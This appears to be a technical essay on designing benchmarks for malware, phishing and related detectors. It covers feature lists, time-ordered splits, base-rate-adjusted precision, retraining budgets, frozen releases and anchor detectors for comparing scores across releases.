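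A Windows program begins with headers that tell the operating system how to load it. Version 3 takes 17 more measurements from two of these headers and adds several groups of features. One group covers the program's digital signature, including whether its certificate is self-signed and how the certificate's date compares with the compilation date. Another covers the Rich header, an undocumented record of how the program was built. Version 3 also searches for 76 text patterns that may reveal what a program does, whereas earlier versions looked for only a few, such as file paths and web addresses. Another 88 features record errors and warnings that occur when software tries to read the file, since malicious programs are often malformed.

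These changes lengthened each row from 2,381 numbers to 2,568. The increase is modest partly because version 3 uses fewer columns for the names of a program's sections. Joyce and colleagues' baseline has a ROC AUC of 0.997, against 0.996 for the 2018 baseline. The two were tested on different files, so the scores can't show whether the new features help.

Version 3 also partly supports other kinds of file. For Linux programs, Android apps, PDFs and damaged Windows programs, it measures only general properties such as size, text patterns and how often each byte value occurs. These fill the first 696 columns, and the rest are zero. On the main test set, detectors trained on these features had a ROC AUC of 0.993 for Linux, 0.991 for PDFs and 0.987 for Android.

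These three types had the lowest ROC AUCs on the challenge set. Evasive files of these types may simply be harder to recognise, but general properties would also produce this pattern if they were enough to detect common malware but too crude for the rest.

The most practical change was replacing the library that reads Windows programs. Versions 1 and 2 used LIEF, and their code worked only with old releases of it, which became harder to install as they aged. A researcher with a detector trained on version 2 therefore had trouble computing its input for a new file, even though the feature list was public. Version 3 uses pefile, a well-supported library that needs no other software.

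The features still depend on a single library. The 88 warning features come from pefile's messages, so a file's features could change if a future version of pefile words or issues its warnings differently. Maintainers should archive a working copy of the whole extraction program, including its libraries, with every release. They should also publish a few harmless test files with their correct feature values, so that users can check their installations against them.

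### A vocabulary that draws on the future

LAMDA, the Android dataset, uses the kinds of feature introduced by Drebin, a malware detector from 2014. Haque and colleagues unpacked each app and recorded items such as the permissions it requests, the sensitive functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. These items are words rather than numbers, and new ones appear all the time. Each distinct item, or token, has a column that contains 1 if the app has the token and 0 if not. This produced 9.69 million columns.

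The researchers then dropped every column whose variance was below 0.001. A token that appears in a share p of apps has a column variance of p(1 − p), so to be kept, it had to appear in at least about 0.1% of apps, or roughly 800 of the 807,000 used to build the vocabulary. This left 4,561 columns, about one in 2,100.

With a stricter cutoff that left 925 columns, the LightGBM detector missed 46.0% of malware from 2016 and 2017, down from 50.5% with the standard list, but its false positive rate rose from 1.9% to 5.9%. A looser cutoff that left 25,460 columns made little difference.

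The vocabulary also draws on later years. Haque and colleagues set aside 20% of each year's apps for testing and built the vocabulary from the rest. Slides from their 2026 conference talk confirm that this covers every year. The main drift experiment trained detectors only on apps from 2013 and 2014, but it relied on columns selected partly using apps from as late as 2025, which nobody building a detector in 2014 could have had.

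The table shows the effect on two hypothetical tokens. Apps from 2013 and 2014 make up 18.6% of LAMDA.

| | Token that dies out | Token that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of apps in 2013–2014 | 0.50% | 0.06% |
| Share of apps in later years | 0% | 0.50% |
| Share of apps over all years | 0.09% | 0.42% |
| In a list built from 2013–2014 | yes | no |
| In a list built from all years | no | yes |

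The list built from all years omits a token that will soon stop being useful and keeps one that will soon become important. A detector trained on the 2013–2014 apps can learn from the second token because about 110 of those apps contain it. Tokens that did not exist before 2015 do less harm because their columns contain only zeros during training, so the detector can't learn from them.

This leak probably makes detectors appear to age more slowly than they would in practice. LAMDA shows decay despite the leak, so the true decay could be somewhat worse. Haque and colleagues have published the data from before the cutoff, so others can rebuild the list from 2013 and 2014 alone and measure the difference.

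The same rule should apply to everything calculated from the data, including scaling and the values that replace missing entries. Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula acknowledge that they computed replacement values before separating training from test data, so test rows could have influenced those values.

An open vocabulary is also awkward to extend. Haque and colleagues advise against adding apps to LAMDA's training set, because new apps would alter the vocabulary and invalidate the choice of columns. Users can add newer test apps, but they lose any token in those apps that has no column. A living benchmark that adds training data would need a new vocabulary for each release.

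One alternative is the hashing trick, which EMBER's version 3 uses for the Rich header. A fixed formula assigns every possible item to one of a set number of columns. The list therefore needs no data to build, cannot leak information from the future, and has a place for items that nobody has seen yet. However, unrelated items sometimes share a column, which can cause detection errors and makes a detector's decisions harder to explain. Hashing still seems worthwhile for a benchmark with regular releases, at least as a second version beside the vocabulary.

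### Tactics the list does not measure

The main objection to any fixed list is that attackers can change something it leaves out. Let φ be the program that turns a sample into a row. If φ(a) = φ(b) for an attack a and a benign sample b, every detector that uses the list must give them the same score, however good its model is. For example, two web requests with the same size and timing can have the same NetFlow fields even if one contains an attack.

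Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, found that many different apps have identical or nearly identical feature rows. Their main concern is that a test app may match a training app, which inflates the detector's score. Removing duplicate files does not prevent this, so maintainers should also look for duplicate rows.

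When identical rows have different labels, maintainers can calculate how much the list limits accuracy. If row v belongs to a_v attacks and b_v benign samples in a test set of N samples, no detector can have an error rate below

Σ min(a_v, b_v) / N

If this minimum rises from one release to the next, the list may be missing a new tactic, although wrong labels can also raise it. The check suits yes/no features like LAMDA's. Rows with many precise measurements rarely match exactly, so their minimum will be close to zero even if the list is poor.

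A feature list can also determine which samples enter a dataset. Haque and colleagues excluded apps that their software could not unpack, which they note was often due to obfuscation. They also mention SoumniBot, a malicious app that disguises the file declaring its permissions and components. Apps that use such a trick may be excluded before anyone tests a detector on them. EMBER's version 3 handles this better because it keeps files that it can't fully read and records what went wrong.

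The best reply to the objection is to give researchers access to the original samples, so that they can measure whatever they like. For legal reasons, EMBER2024 does this indirectly, by providing code to download the files from VirusTotal. Android researchers can get samples from AndroZoo. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2026) consider Android uniquely well placed because such collections are large, timestamped and continuously updated. Packet recordings serve the same purpose for network traffic. Sarhan and colleagues could convert a dataset from 2015 only because its makers had published the recordings.

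Original recordings and files can be large or slow to download. The recordings behind UNSW-NB15 take up 100 GB, compared with 0.55 GB for its original features. Downloading all 3.2 million EMBER2024 files would take more than five months at 20,000 a day, the request limit on Salem's academic VirusTotal licence. EMBER2024 also publishes readable measurements for each file, along with the code that turns them into numbers. Researchers can therefore encode the same measurements differently without downloading the files, though they can't add new measurements.

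Maintainers also need to update the feature list. They should number each version and, when a new one appears, recompute older releases with it so that developers can train on the full history. They should change the list much less often than they add samples, because developers would have to retrain a detector built for 2,381 inputs before it could accept 2,568.

The objection is therefore decisive against a benchmark that publishes only rows of features, but much weaker against one that keeps its samples accessible. Such a benchmark could run one ranking in which every detector uses the standard list, so that differences in score reflect the models, and a second in which developers can use any measurement of the original samples. If detectors in the second ranking began to do much better on new attacks than those in the first, the maintainers would know that the standard list needed a new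 version.

### Images, recordings and text

Most modern deepfake and jailbreak detectors take raw images, audio or text as input and learn their own features. A benchmark for them has to standardise the input given to the detector instead of a feature list. For media, this includes the file format, resolution, compression and audio sampling rate. For prompts, it includes the character encoding, the maximum length, and whether the detector receives the user's message alone or the whole conversation.

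The way samples are processed and formatted can change scores as much as the feature list can. If only the real photographs have been through a social network, a detector can identify them by their compression, so maintainers should process both classes in the same way. They should also keep the untouched originals, because heavy compression can erase signs of forgery. Prompts also need consistent formatting, because changes such as wrapping them in JSON can cause false alarms.

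Steps specific to one detector are best left to its developers. For instance, if a benchmark cropped every face with PulseGuard's old face finder, which has trouble with turned heads, every entry would have the same trouble. Maintainers could offer ready-made crops, as long as entrants may start from the full video instead.

Standard metadata lets users compare results on the same kinds of sample across datasets. For each fake, maintainers should record the generator and its version, the generator's release date, the date they made or found the sample, and any later editing. For each jailbreak prompt, they should record the date, language, source and general method. Detectors must not receive any of this information as input, and maintainers should remove it from file names and embedded tags, where it could reveal the label.

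## Splitting by time and scoring within one release

Once the samples have labels and features, maintainers must decide which samples developers may train on, which to use for testing, and how to turn a detector's mistakes into a score. The standard method in machine learning is to shuffle the data. In tenfold cross-validation, researchers divide the samples into ten random parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Shuffling does little harm when next year's inputs will resemble this year's, but with malware it lets a detector train on families that did not yet exist when some of its test samples appeared.

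### TESSERACT's three constraints

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three constraints on tests of malware detectors. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. In each test period, the malicious and benign samples must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share the detector would encounter in use, which they estimated at about 10% for Android apps.

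They measured what happens when a test breaks these constraints, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid looks at which functions in an app call which others. In the time-ordered tests, the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test design | Malware in training and test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
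|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cross-validation | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 10% | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 10% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three constraints met | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Time-ordered, but mostly malware | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

MaMaDroid lost 51 points between cross-validation and the realistic test, consistent with the paper's statement that removing the bias can lower performance by up to 50%. Cross-validation inflates scores mostly because a random split usually puts some members of each malware family in the training data, so the detector rarely has to recognise a new family.

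The high F1 scores in the last row mean almost nothing, because when 90% of the test apps are malware, a program that flags every app has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. MaMaDroid barely beat that, and Drebin did slightly worse. With 10% malware, flagging every app would give an F1 of only 0.18. The MaMaDroid paper had reported an F1 of up to 0.99, from a test with 86% malware.

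When malware and benign apps come from different periods, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by looking for Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. This can raise or lower the score, but either way the score no longer measures malware detection. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiments on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and found that the mismatch lowered Drebin's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30 but hardly affected DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. A clue to an app's age probably helps only if the two classes differ in age the same way in the test as in training.

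Matching the dates of malware and benign apps is also not enough if their sources differ. Chow and colleagues took malware from one group of app markets and benign apps from another. HCC, a recent detector, had an F1 of 0.94 on test apps collected the same way, and 0.08 when the researchers swapped the markets.

According to Le, random splits are still useful for showing whether a model can separate the two classes, but only a time-ordered split shows whether it will work next month. If both tests have the same base rate, the gap between their scores roughly measures drift. Le also warns against copying or synthesising extra attack samples to balance the data before splitting it, because near-copies of test samples then end up in the training set. He calls this the most common defect in detection research.

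### Which date to sort by

A time-ordered split depends on reliable dates, and an Android app has several. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date inside the app's code file. Attackers can alter that date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Other options are the dates when the app reached Google Play, AndroZoo or VirusTotal.

Chow and colleagues compared VirusTotal's first-seen dates with publication dates for 430,000 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. The first-seen dates tracked the publication dates only slightly better than randomly chosen later dates did, and for malware from 2023 they were no better at all. The researchers recommend publication dates for any test meant to represent an app market. Most Windows programs have no recorded publication date, so first-seen dates remain the practical choice for them. Where samples have two plausible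 dates, maintainers could split the data by each date and score detectors on both splits. If the scores differ much, the time order is too uncertain to support comparisons between detectors with similar scores.

### One number for performance over time

A long test produces a series of scores, usually one a month. To compare detectors, Pendlebury and colleagues reduce the series to a single figure called the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods, then

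AUT = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2, summing from k = 1 to N − 1

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive periods. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.70.

Very different histories can produce the same figure, so the table adds a second measure, the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of periods. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) uses it to track monthly F1.

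| F1 in four periods | AUT | Slope per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.14 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.14 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The slope separates decline from improvement, but it makes the sudden collapse in the last row look milder than the steady decline in the first. AUT also gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others, so a collapse lowers the score less if it comes in the last period. Anyone deciding when to replace a detector needs to see the score for every period.

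Kan and colleagues found that Drebin and DeepDrebin had almost equal AUTs over 48 months, 0.50 and 0.49. Drebin's yearly figures were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, and DeepDrebin's were 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.37, so DeepDrebin was ahead only in the second year. The original two-year study had found DeepDrebin, the neural network, more robust, by 0.64 to 0.58, but that lead disappeared when the test ran for four years.

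A detector's score also depends on the starting year. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the year after. On one dataset, MalScan had an AUT between 0.42 and 0.53 in the first three tests and 0.83 in the last. It beat Drebin in the last test but trailed it by at least 0.10 in the others. They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all the starting years, which gives 0.72 ± 0.06 for Drebin and 0.56 ± 0.16 for MalScan. Only seven of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed came with tests on more than one time split. A release that covers little more than a year, like EMBER2024, could be tested from several starting points by using training windows of a few months.

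In *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) object that AUT ignores the number of samples in each period, so they weight each period's F1 by that number. Their concern is justified, because leaving out a single month with 75 samples raised HCC's average from 0.46 to 0.49 in one of Chow and colleagues' experiments. But this weighting makes the score depend on how many samples the collectors happened to gather, and a real collapse in performance barely affects the score if it occurs in a month with few samples. With equal weekly quotas, the two methods give nearly the same score. Otherwise, maintainers should publish the score and sample count for every period so that users can calculate either average.

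Each period also needs enough samples. Pendlebury and colleagues aim for at least 1,000 apps per period. If 10% of 1,000 apps are malware, only 100 are malicious, so the measured false negative rate can have a standard error of up to five percentage points.

### Precision at the base rate of real use

In the EMBER2024 example, precision fell quickly as attacks became rarer. The table below gives the false positive rate that detector would need for nine in ten alarms to be real, calculated the same way and assuming it still catches 94.48% of malware.

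With π as the base rate and R as the share of attacks the detector catches, the false positive rate (FPR) for a given precision is

FPR = π · R · (1 − precision) / [(1 − π) · precision]

| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate needed for 90% precision | False alarms on EMBER2024's 303,000 benign test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 10.5% | 31,800 |
| 10% | 91% | 1.2% | 3,530 |
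| 1% | 49% | 0.11% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.011% | 32 |

These targets are lenient, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more attacks through. The last row shows why Joyce and colleagues say that measuring very low false positive rates takes large test sets. If a detector's true rate produces 32 false alarms on average, the count will often vary between 21 and 43 by chance alone. Even a test with 303,000 benign files could not reliably show which of two good detectors is better at that false positive rate, and a few dozen wrong labels would make the result unreliable.

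Developers must also choose the threshold before they see the test data. The 94.48% figure comes from a curve drawn on the test set, so it shows what the detector could achieve with the ideal threshold for those files. A threshold chosen earlier may not keep the false positive rate at its target. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of Windows files from the BODMAS dataset and set its threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate. Over the following months, the ROC AUC never fell below 0.9986, but the actual false positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. If one file in 1,000 is malicious and a detector catches 97% of malware, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.62% would cut precision from 49% to 14%.

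An average of ROC AUC or PR AUC over time would not reveal this problem, since neither measure uses a threshold. *SEED* (2026), for example, calculates AUT from PR AUC. That is a fair way to compare how well detectors rank files, but a benchmark should also report each detector's false positive rate at its preset threshold in each period.

### How PhreshPhish builds its tests

Phishing research has the same problem with base rates, and several well-known detectors were tested on datasets that were half phishing. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) is more carefully designed. The team, at the software company OpenText, collected about 617,000 web pages between July 2024 and December 2025, about 250,000 of them phishing. Most of the benign pages were ones that users of the company's security software had visited.

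The test pages are all newer than the training pages. Dalton and colleagues then removed any test page whose text was too similar to a training page, because criminals often build many sites from one ready-made kit. For the benchmark itself, they also removed near-copies within the test set and added about 1,000 benign pages from the 173 brands that phishers imitate most.

Next they made the test harder by removing some of the easy phishing pages. They ran a classifier on the test pages and counted a phishing page as easy if the classifier correctly identified it with a score above 0.85. They deleted a random selection of these pages, equal to 10% of the dataset. They then drew 975 smaller test sets, each with phishing at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of pages. They drew 586 sets at the lowest rate and only five at the highest, because a set with very few phishing pages gives an unreliable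 score, so more sets are needed for the average.

The table shows precision when each detector catches 90% of phishing pages. The 24% row is the full benchmark.

| Share of phishing pages | Fine-tuned language model | Linear model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97.5% | 89.6% | 93.5% |
| 5% | 85.8% | 59.5% | 78.6% |
| 1% | 54.3% | 21.9% | 41.5% |
| 0.1% | 15.6% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
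| 0.05% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 3.9% |

Almost all of the fall comes from the arithmetic in the formula above, because the detector performs about equally well in every row. Putting the fine-tuned model's results into that formula gives a false positive rate between about 0.5% and 0.8% each time, so a user could have predicted the bottom row fairly well from the top one.

The choice of measure can change the ranking. At a 0.05% base rate, Gemini's precision is more than twice the linear model's when both catch 90% of phishing. But Gemini's average precision over all levels of recall is only 0.10, against 0.22 for the linear model. The linear model must therefore be more precise than Gemini when each flags only the pages it is surest about, which suits a product that blocks pages automatically.

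Filtering for difficulty removes attacks that one particular classifier found easy, so it may put detectors that work like that classifier at a disadvantage. Removing near-copies also makes phishers appear to reuse kits less often than they do. Because the benchmark combines realistic base rates with unusually hard pages, its precision figures are probably lower than users would see. Dalton and colleagues publish the test set as it was before the difficulty filter, and developers should report results on both versions.

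### Balanced or realistic test sets

Haque and colleagues reject TESSERACT's 10% rule for LAMDA. They aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps a year, but a shortage of malware in some years left the dataset 37% malicious. They argue that a detector trained mostly on benign apps may learn a skewed picture of malware, and that a balanced dataset covers more families and evasive techniques.

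A larger share of malware does improve coverage of rare families. In a sample of 10,000 apps, a family that accounts for one malicious app in 1,000 would appear about five times if half the apps are malware, but only about once if 10% are. Having more attacks also makes the estimate of the false negative rate more precise.

However, the argument about learning concerns the training data, and TESSERACT restricts the base rate only in the test data. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend tuning the share of malware in the training data. Raising that share from 10% to 25% improved Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.62, with about 1,000 fewer missed attacks and 1,200 more false alarms. MaMaDroid's AUT rose more, from 0.32 to 0.53, when half of its training data was malware.

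Unadjusted scores from a balanced test are misleading, though. Chow and colleagues built datasets with the same number of malicious apps but different numbers of benign ones. The detector HCC had an average AUT of 0.60 when 42% of the apps were malware and 0.46 when 10% were. Another detector, RAMDA, fell from 0.55 to 0.27. The share of malware in the training data also changed, so the share in the test data may not explain the whole difference.

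The best solution is to collect plenty of both classes and correct for the base rate when scoring. In a balanced test set, counting each benign app nine times gives the precision and F1 expected at 10% malware. This keeps all the attacks, and it works as long as the samples of each class are representative. At very low base rates, a few false alarms can determine the score, because each benign app counts so many times (999 at 0.1% malware).

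No single base rate is realistic for every use. Pendlebury and colleagues based their 10% rate on estimates that 6% to 18.8% of Android apps are malware, and they note that malware is the majority in some records of software downloads. Kan and colleagues warn against treating 10% as a universal standard. A release should therefore report the two error rates and the precision at several base rates, including one that suits the detector's most common use.

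### Fixed and retrained detectors

A test of a fixed detector shows how long it stays accurate without updates. Most companies update their detectors, and a test can imitate this by retraining the detector between periods. The result then depends heavily on how many new labels the detector receives. Pendlebury and colleagues updated Drebin every month, using labels for the apps it classified with the least confidence.

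| New apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | Drebin's AUT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half of the possible improvement. Labelling all of them would require about 100 labels a day, and the paper cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand.

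Retraining also helped the Windows detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. In the last two months, the version retrained monthly caught 99.5% of malware, while the fixed version caught 96.2%. But retraining does not always stop the decline. Herzog and colleagues updated ten Android detectors monthly with 50 to 400 new labels, and on apps from 2021 to 2024, every detector's F1 fell over time regardless of the number of labels. On two older datasets, the detectors they tested did not decline this way.

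Some detectors can also leave a doubtful sample unclassified. Drebin's AUT rose to 0.72 without any new labels when it left 10,283 apps, about one in seven, unclassified. That score covers only the classified apps, and somebody would have to examine the rest.

Developers of a fixed detector should disclose the date of its newest training sample, how they chose the threshold and settings, and the false-positive and false-negative rates in each period. If the detector contains a language model, they should also give that model's version and training cut-off, because the model's original training data may include attacks from the test period.

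Developers of a retrained detector should also disclose the update schedule, the number of labels, how they chose which samples to label, and any samples the detector left unclassified. They must score each period before training on it. They should not use a label before it would have been available in practice, which is an easy mistake with a published dataset because all the labels are available at once. For example, a benign label in EMBER2024 requires a scan at least 30 days after the file first appears, so an update on 1 March could not use benign files that first appeared in mid-February.

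A benchmark should rank fixed and retrained detectors separately and give all retrained detectors the same label budget. In TESSERACT, 709 labels raised Drebin's AUT by 13 points, twice the gap between Drebin and the neural network that beat it.

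## Comparing scores across releases

If the best detector on one release catches 96% of attacks and the best on the next catches 91%, detectors may have become worse or attacks may have become harder to detect. Steady scores are just as ambiguous. EMBER's baseline detectors had a ROC AUC of 0.996 on the 2018 files and 0.997 on the 2024 files. Either Windows malware detection barely changed in six years, or it improved about as fast as the malware did. Running the 2018 detector on the 2024 files would help distinguish these explanations, but that requires getting its outdated feature code to work.

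### Which detector is better, and is detection improving?

Someone choosing a detector today can run every candidate on the newest release under the same rules and ignore older scores. Checking whether detection is improving requires comparing scores from different dates, with either the detector or the test kept the same.

The table shows the share of attacks each detector catches in a hypothetical case where researchers have run an older and a newer detector on both releases.

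| | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older detector | 96% | 88% |
| Newer detector | 95% | 91% |

Published results would usually compare 96% with 91%, each detector's score on the release of its own time. If S(d, r) is the score of detector d on release r, that fall of five points is the sum of two differences:

S(new, 2) − S(old, 1) = [S(new, 2) − S(old, 2)] + [S(old, 2) − S(old, 1)] = 3 − 8

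The older detector scores eight points lower on the current attacks than on those in release 1. The newer detector catches three points more of the current attacks than the older one does, so the total fall is five points. The fall can also be split using the newer detector's score on release 1. The newer detector scores one point lower than the older one on release 1, and its own score drops four points between release 1 and the current release. Both calculations are correct, because how much harder a release is depends on the detector.

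The fall from 96% to 91% also matters because it means that up-to-date detectors stop a smaller share of current attacks than they used to, even though they have improved against those attacks. A benchmark should therefore publish the whole table, which requires unaltered old releases and old detectors that still run.

### Releases that never change

To freeze a release, maintainers first finalize its samples, labels, splits, feature code and scoring code. They compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every file and list the hashes in a manifest. The manifest's own hash serves as a short identifier for the whole release, and users can recompute the hashes to check that they have the right data. If anyone finds an error, the maintainers leave the old release unchanged and issue a new one. Anyone who publishes a score states which release it belongs to.

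Even small label corrections need a new release. Suppose release 1.0 has 10,000 benign files and detector A flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 1%. Analysts then discover that 40 of the flagged files are malware, and the maintainers correct the labels in release 1.1. Detector B's developers test it only on release 1.1, where its rate is 0.8%, so it appears to beat A's 1%. But on release 1.1, A flags 60 of 9,960 benign files, or 0.6%. If the maintainers had corrected the labels without a new release, nobody could tell from the published scores that the comparison was unfair.

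*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out such rules as a maintenance contract. The benchmark covers "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to extend AI agents. It has 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones from public sources.

| Change | What maintainers do | Earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer documentation | Log the change and leave the data alone | Remain comparable |
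| Clearer licence terms | Adjust what they distribute | Remain comparable |
| Corrected label or content | Issue a new release and recompute whatever the correction affects | Belong to the old release |
| Added, removed or updated source | Issue a new release after checking again for duplicates and conflicting labels | Belong to the old release |
| New split or test protocol | Give the protocol a version and keep the old one available | Keep their original meaning |
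| New detector on the leaderboard | Record its inputs, settings, release, protocol and measures | Remain comparable |

The contract also requires anyone reporting a result to name the test protocol, the detector's input and settings, and the measures used. Naming the release alone is not enough, because scores on the same release can vary with the test protocol. In the benchmark's own results on a single release, one type of detector had an average F1 over the two classes of 0.932 with a random split, 0.916 when the researchers kept similar malicious skills on the same side of the split, and 0.665 when they tested on sources left out of training.

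The public copy differs slightly from the data behind those results because five malicious skills contained sensitive credentials, and the researchers published cleaned versions of them. Changing five texts out of 9,740 will hardly affect a score, but the cleaned texts' hashes will not match the originals, so a manifest should list both versions.

*RealVuln*, the source-code benchmark, also uses a manifest hash as its identifier, but the paper does not list the scoring code among the things the manifest fixes. That code accepts a reported flaw if it is within ten lines of the labelled one. If the maintainers reduced the limit to five lines, scores could fall while the identifier stayed the same. The scoring code is public, so users could trace the change, but including its hash in the manifest would be safer.

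The choice of measure also needs protection, because switching measures between releases could change which scanner ranks first even if the data and scanners stayed the same. RealVuln's main measure, F3, gives recall nine times the weight of precision and ranks a scanner called Kolega.Dev first, with 73.0. By F1, which weights them equally, Kolega.Dev ranks sixth, with 52.4. Developers of Kolega.Dev wrote the RealVuln paper, which discloses the connection and includes both rankings.

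Some tests also depend on services outside the dataset. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, runs its own copies of 31 web services, such as email and banking, because live sites change their layout and block automated visitors. Similarly, a phishing benchmark should store its pages and any outside information that detectors may look up.

### Anchor detectors

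Maintainers archive an anchor detector and run it unchanged on successive releases. Any change in its score therefore comes from the test or from chance. Suppose anchor A catches 96% of attacks on release 1 and anchor B catches 92%. The table shows two possible outcomes on release 2.

| Anchor | Release 1 | Release 2 if the shift is uniform | Release 2 if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 88% (−8) | 80% (−16) |
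| B | 92% | 84% (−8) | 86% (−6) |

If both anchors lose eight points on release 2, maintainers can link the releases by adding eight points to release 2 scores. A new detector that catches 90% of attacks on release 2 would probably have caught about 98% on release 1. If A instead falls 16 points to 80% and B falls 6 points to 86%, no single correction works. Adding 16 points would give the new detector an impossible 106%, while adding 6 would give it 96%.

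A reversal is still informative. It would happen if a fifth of the attacks in release 2 were of a new type, A caught 16% of that type and B caught 62%, and both did as well as before on the older types. Maintainers who report results by attack type could continue the series for the older types and start a separate one for the new type.

Even when both anchors shift by the same number of points, adding that shift to another detector's score is reliable only if the detector scores close to the anchors. In the example, A's misses tripled, from 4% to 12%, while B's only doubled, from 8% to 16%. Statisticians often compare percentages on the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which reflects such relative differences. A straight line through the two anchors on that scale gives the new detector 97% on release 1, close to the 98% from simple addition. But for a weak detector that catches 50% on release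 2, addition gives 58% and the logit line gives 23%.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, shows that this happens with real benchmarks. If g is the chosen scale, a link between two versions of a test has the form

g(new score) = α + β · g(old score)

and a constant correction works only if β is 1. Costa compared the scores of six language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The estimate of β was 0.98 on the logit scale and 1.31 on raw percentages, so whether a constant correction seems to work depends on the scale.

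Costa also compared two versions of a test from METR, which estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete half the time. Seven systems had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, β was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a system that could handle tasks twice as long as another system could on the old version could handle tasks about 2.3 times as long on the new one.

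With six or seven shared systems, such a comparison can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from β = 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 systems if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. A panel of that size is realistic for Windows malware, where Ponte and colleagues compared 30 detectors in one study. Costa recommends choosing anchors from different model families and across the range of earlier scores.

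Anchors must also be able to score worse when a release gets harder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests detectors of face morphs, photographs that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. In conference slides, NIST (2022) lists four algorithms that missed nearly all of 323 morphs in September 2019, at a false positive rate of 1%. Their miss rate at that setting could barely have risen, even if the morphs had become much harder to detect.

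Attackers also adapt to popular detectors, so a popular anchor may lose more performance than a detector that attackers have never tested against. Its loss then overstates how much harder the attacks are in general. This probably happened to the two baselines in ASVspoof 5. A panel should therefore include some detectors that outsiders cannot query. If these lose much less performance than the popular ones, attackers have probably adapted to particular detectors.

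Maintainers should run each anchor detector at its original threshold to separate the effects of new attacks from those of new benign inputs. If they reset the threshold on every release to keep the false positive rate at 1%, a change in benign software could look like a change in malware.

They should also archive the software that runs the anchor. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the same language model can give different outputs for the same input when different programs run it. A detector available only as an online service is a poor anchor because its owner can change it at any time.

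### Whether the ranking holds

A simpler check is whether two releases put the same detectors in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If n detectors change rank by d₁, d₂ and so on, and there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

The result is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is completely reversed.

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for an automatically updated test of models that answer questions about images. For the overall scores of six models on the original and updated tests, ρ was 0.83, and the researchers conclude that the order largely held. But with six models, ρ would be 0.83 even if first and second place, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth had all swapped, so that no model kept its rank. A rough 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.05 to 0.98.

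The averages also hide differences between tasks. When the researchers treated each model's score on each task as a separate data point, ρ was only 0.43.

They then built another version of the update, using Alibaba's Qwen3 models instead of OpenAI's. Its ρ with the original test was again 0.83, but a different model came first. Qwen2.5-VL ranked first and Qwen3-VL third on the version built with OpenAI's models, and the two swapped places on the version built with Qwen3 models. The swap could be due to chance, or a model may do better on questions that closely related models helped create.

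Rank correlation does not measure the level of scores. If every detector lost 30 points, ρ would still be 1. A security benchmark can also have a low ρ without being faulty. Liu and colleagues chose new images that resembled the old ones to test the same abilities with fresh material. A malware benchmark that chose samples this way would keep its rankings stable by leaving out new kinds of attack. Maintainers should treat a sudden fall in ρ as a reason to look for a new attack type or a collection error, and should not select samples to prevent it.

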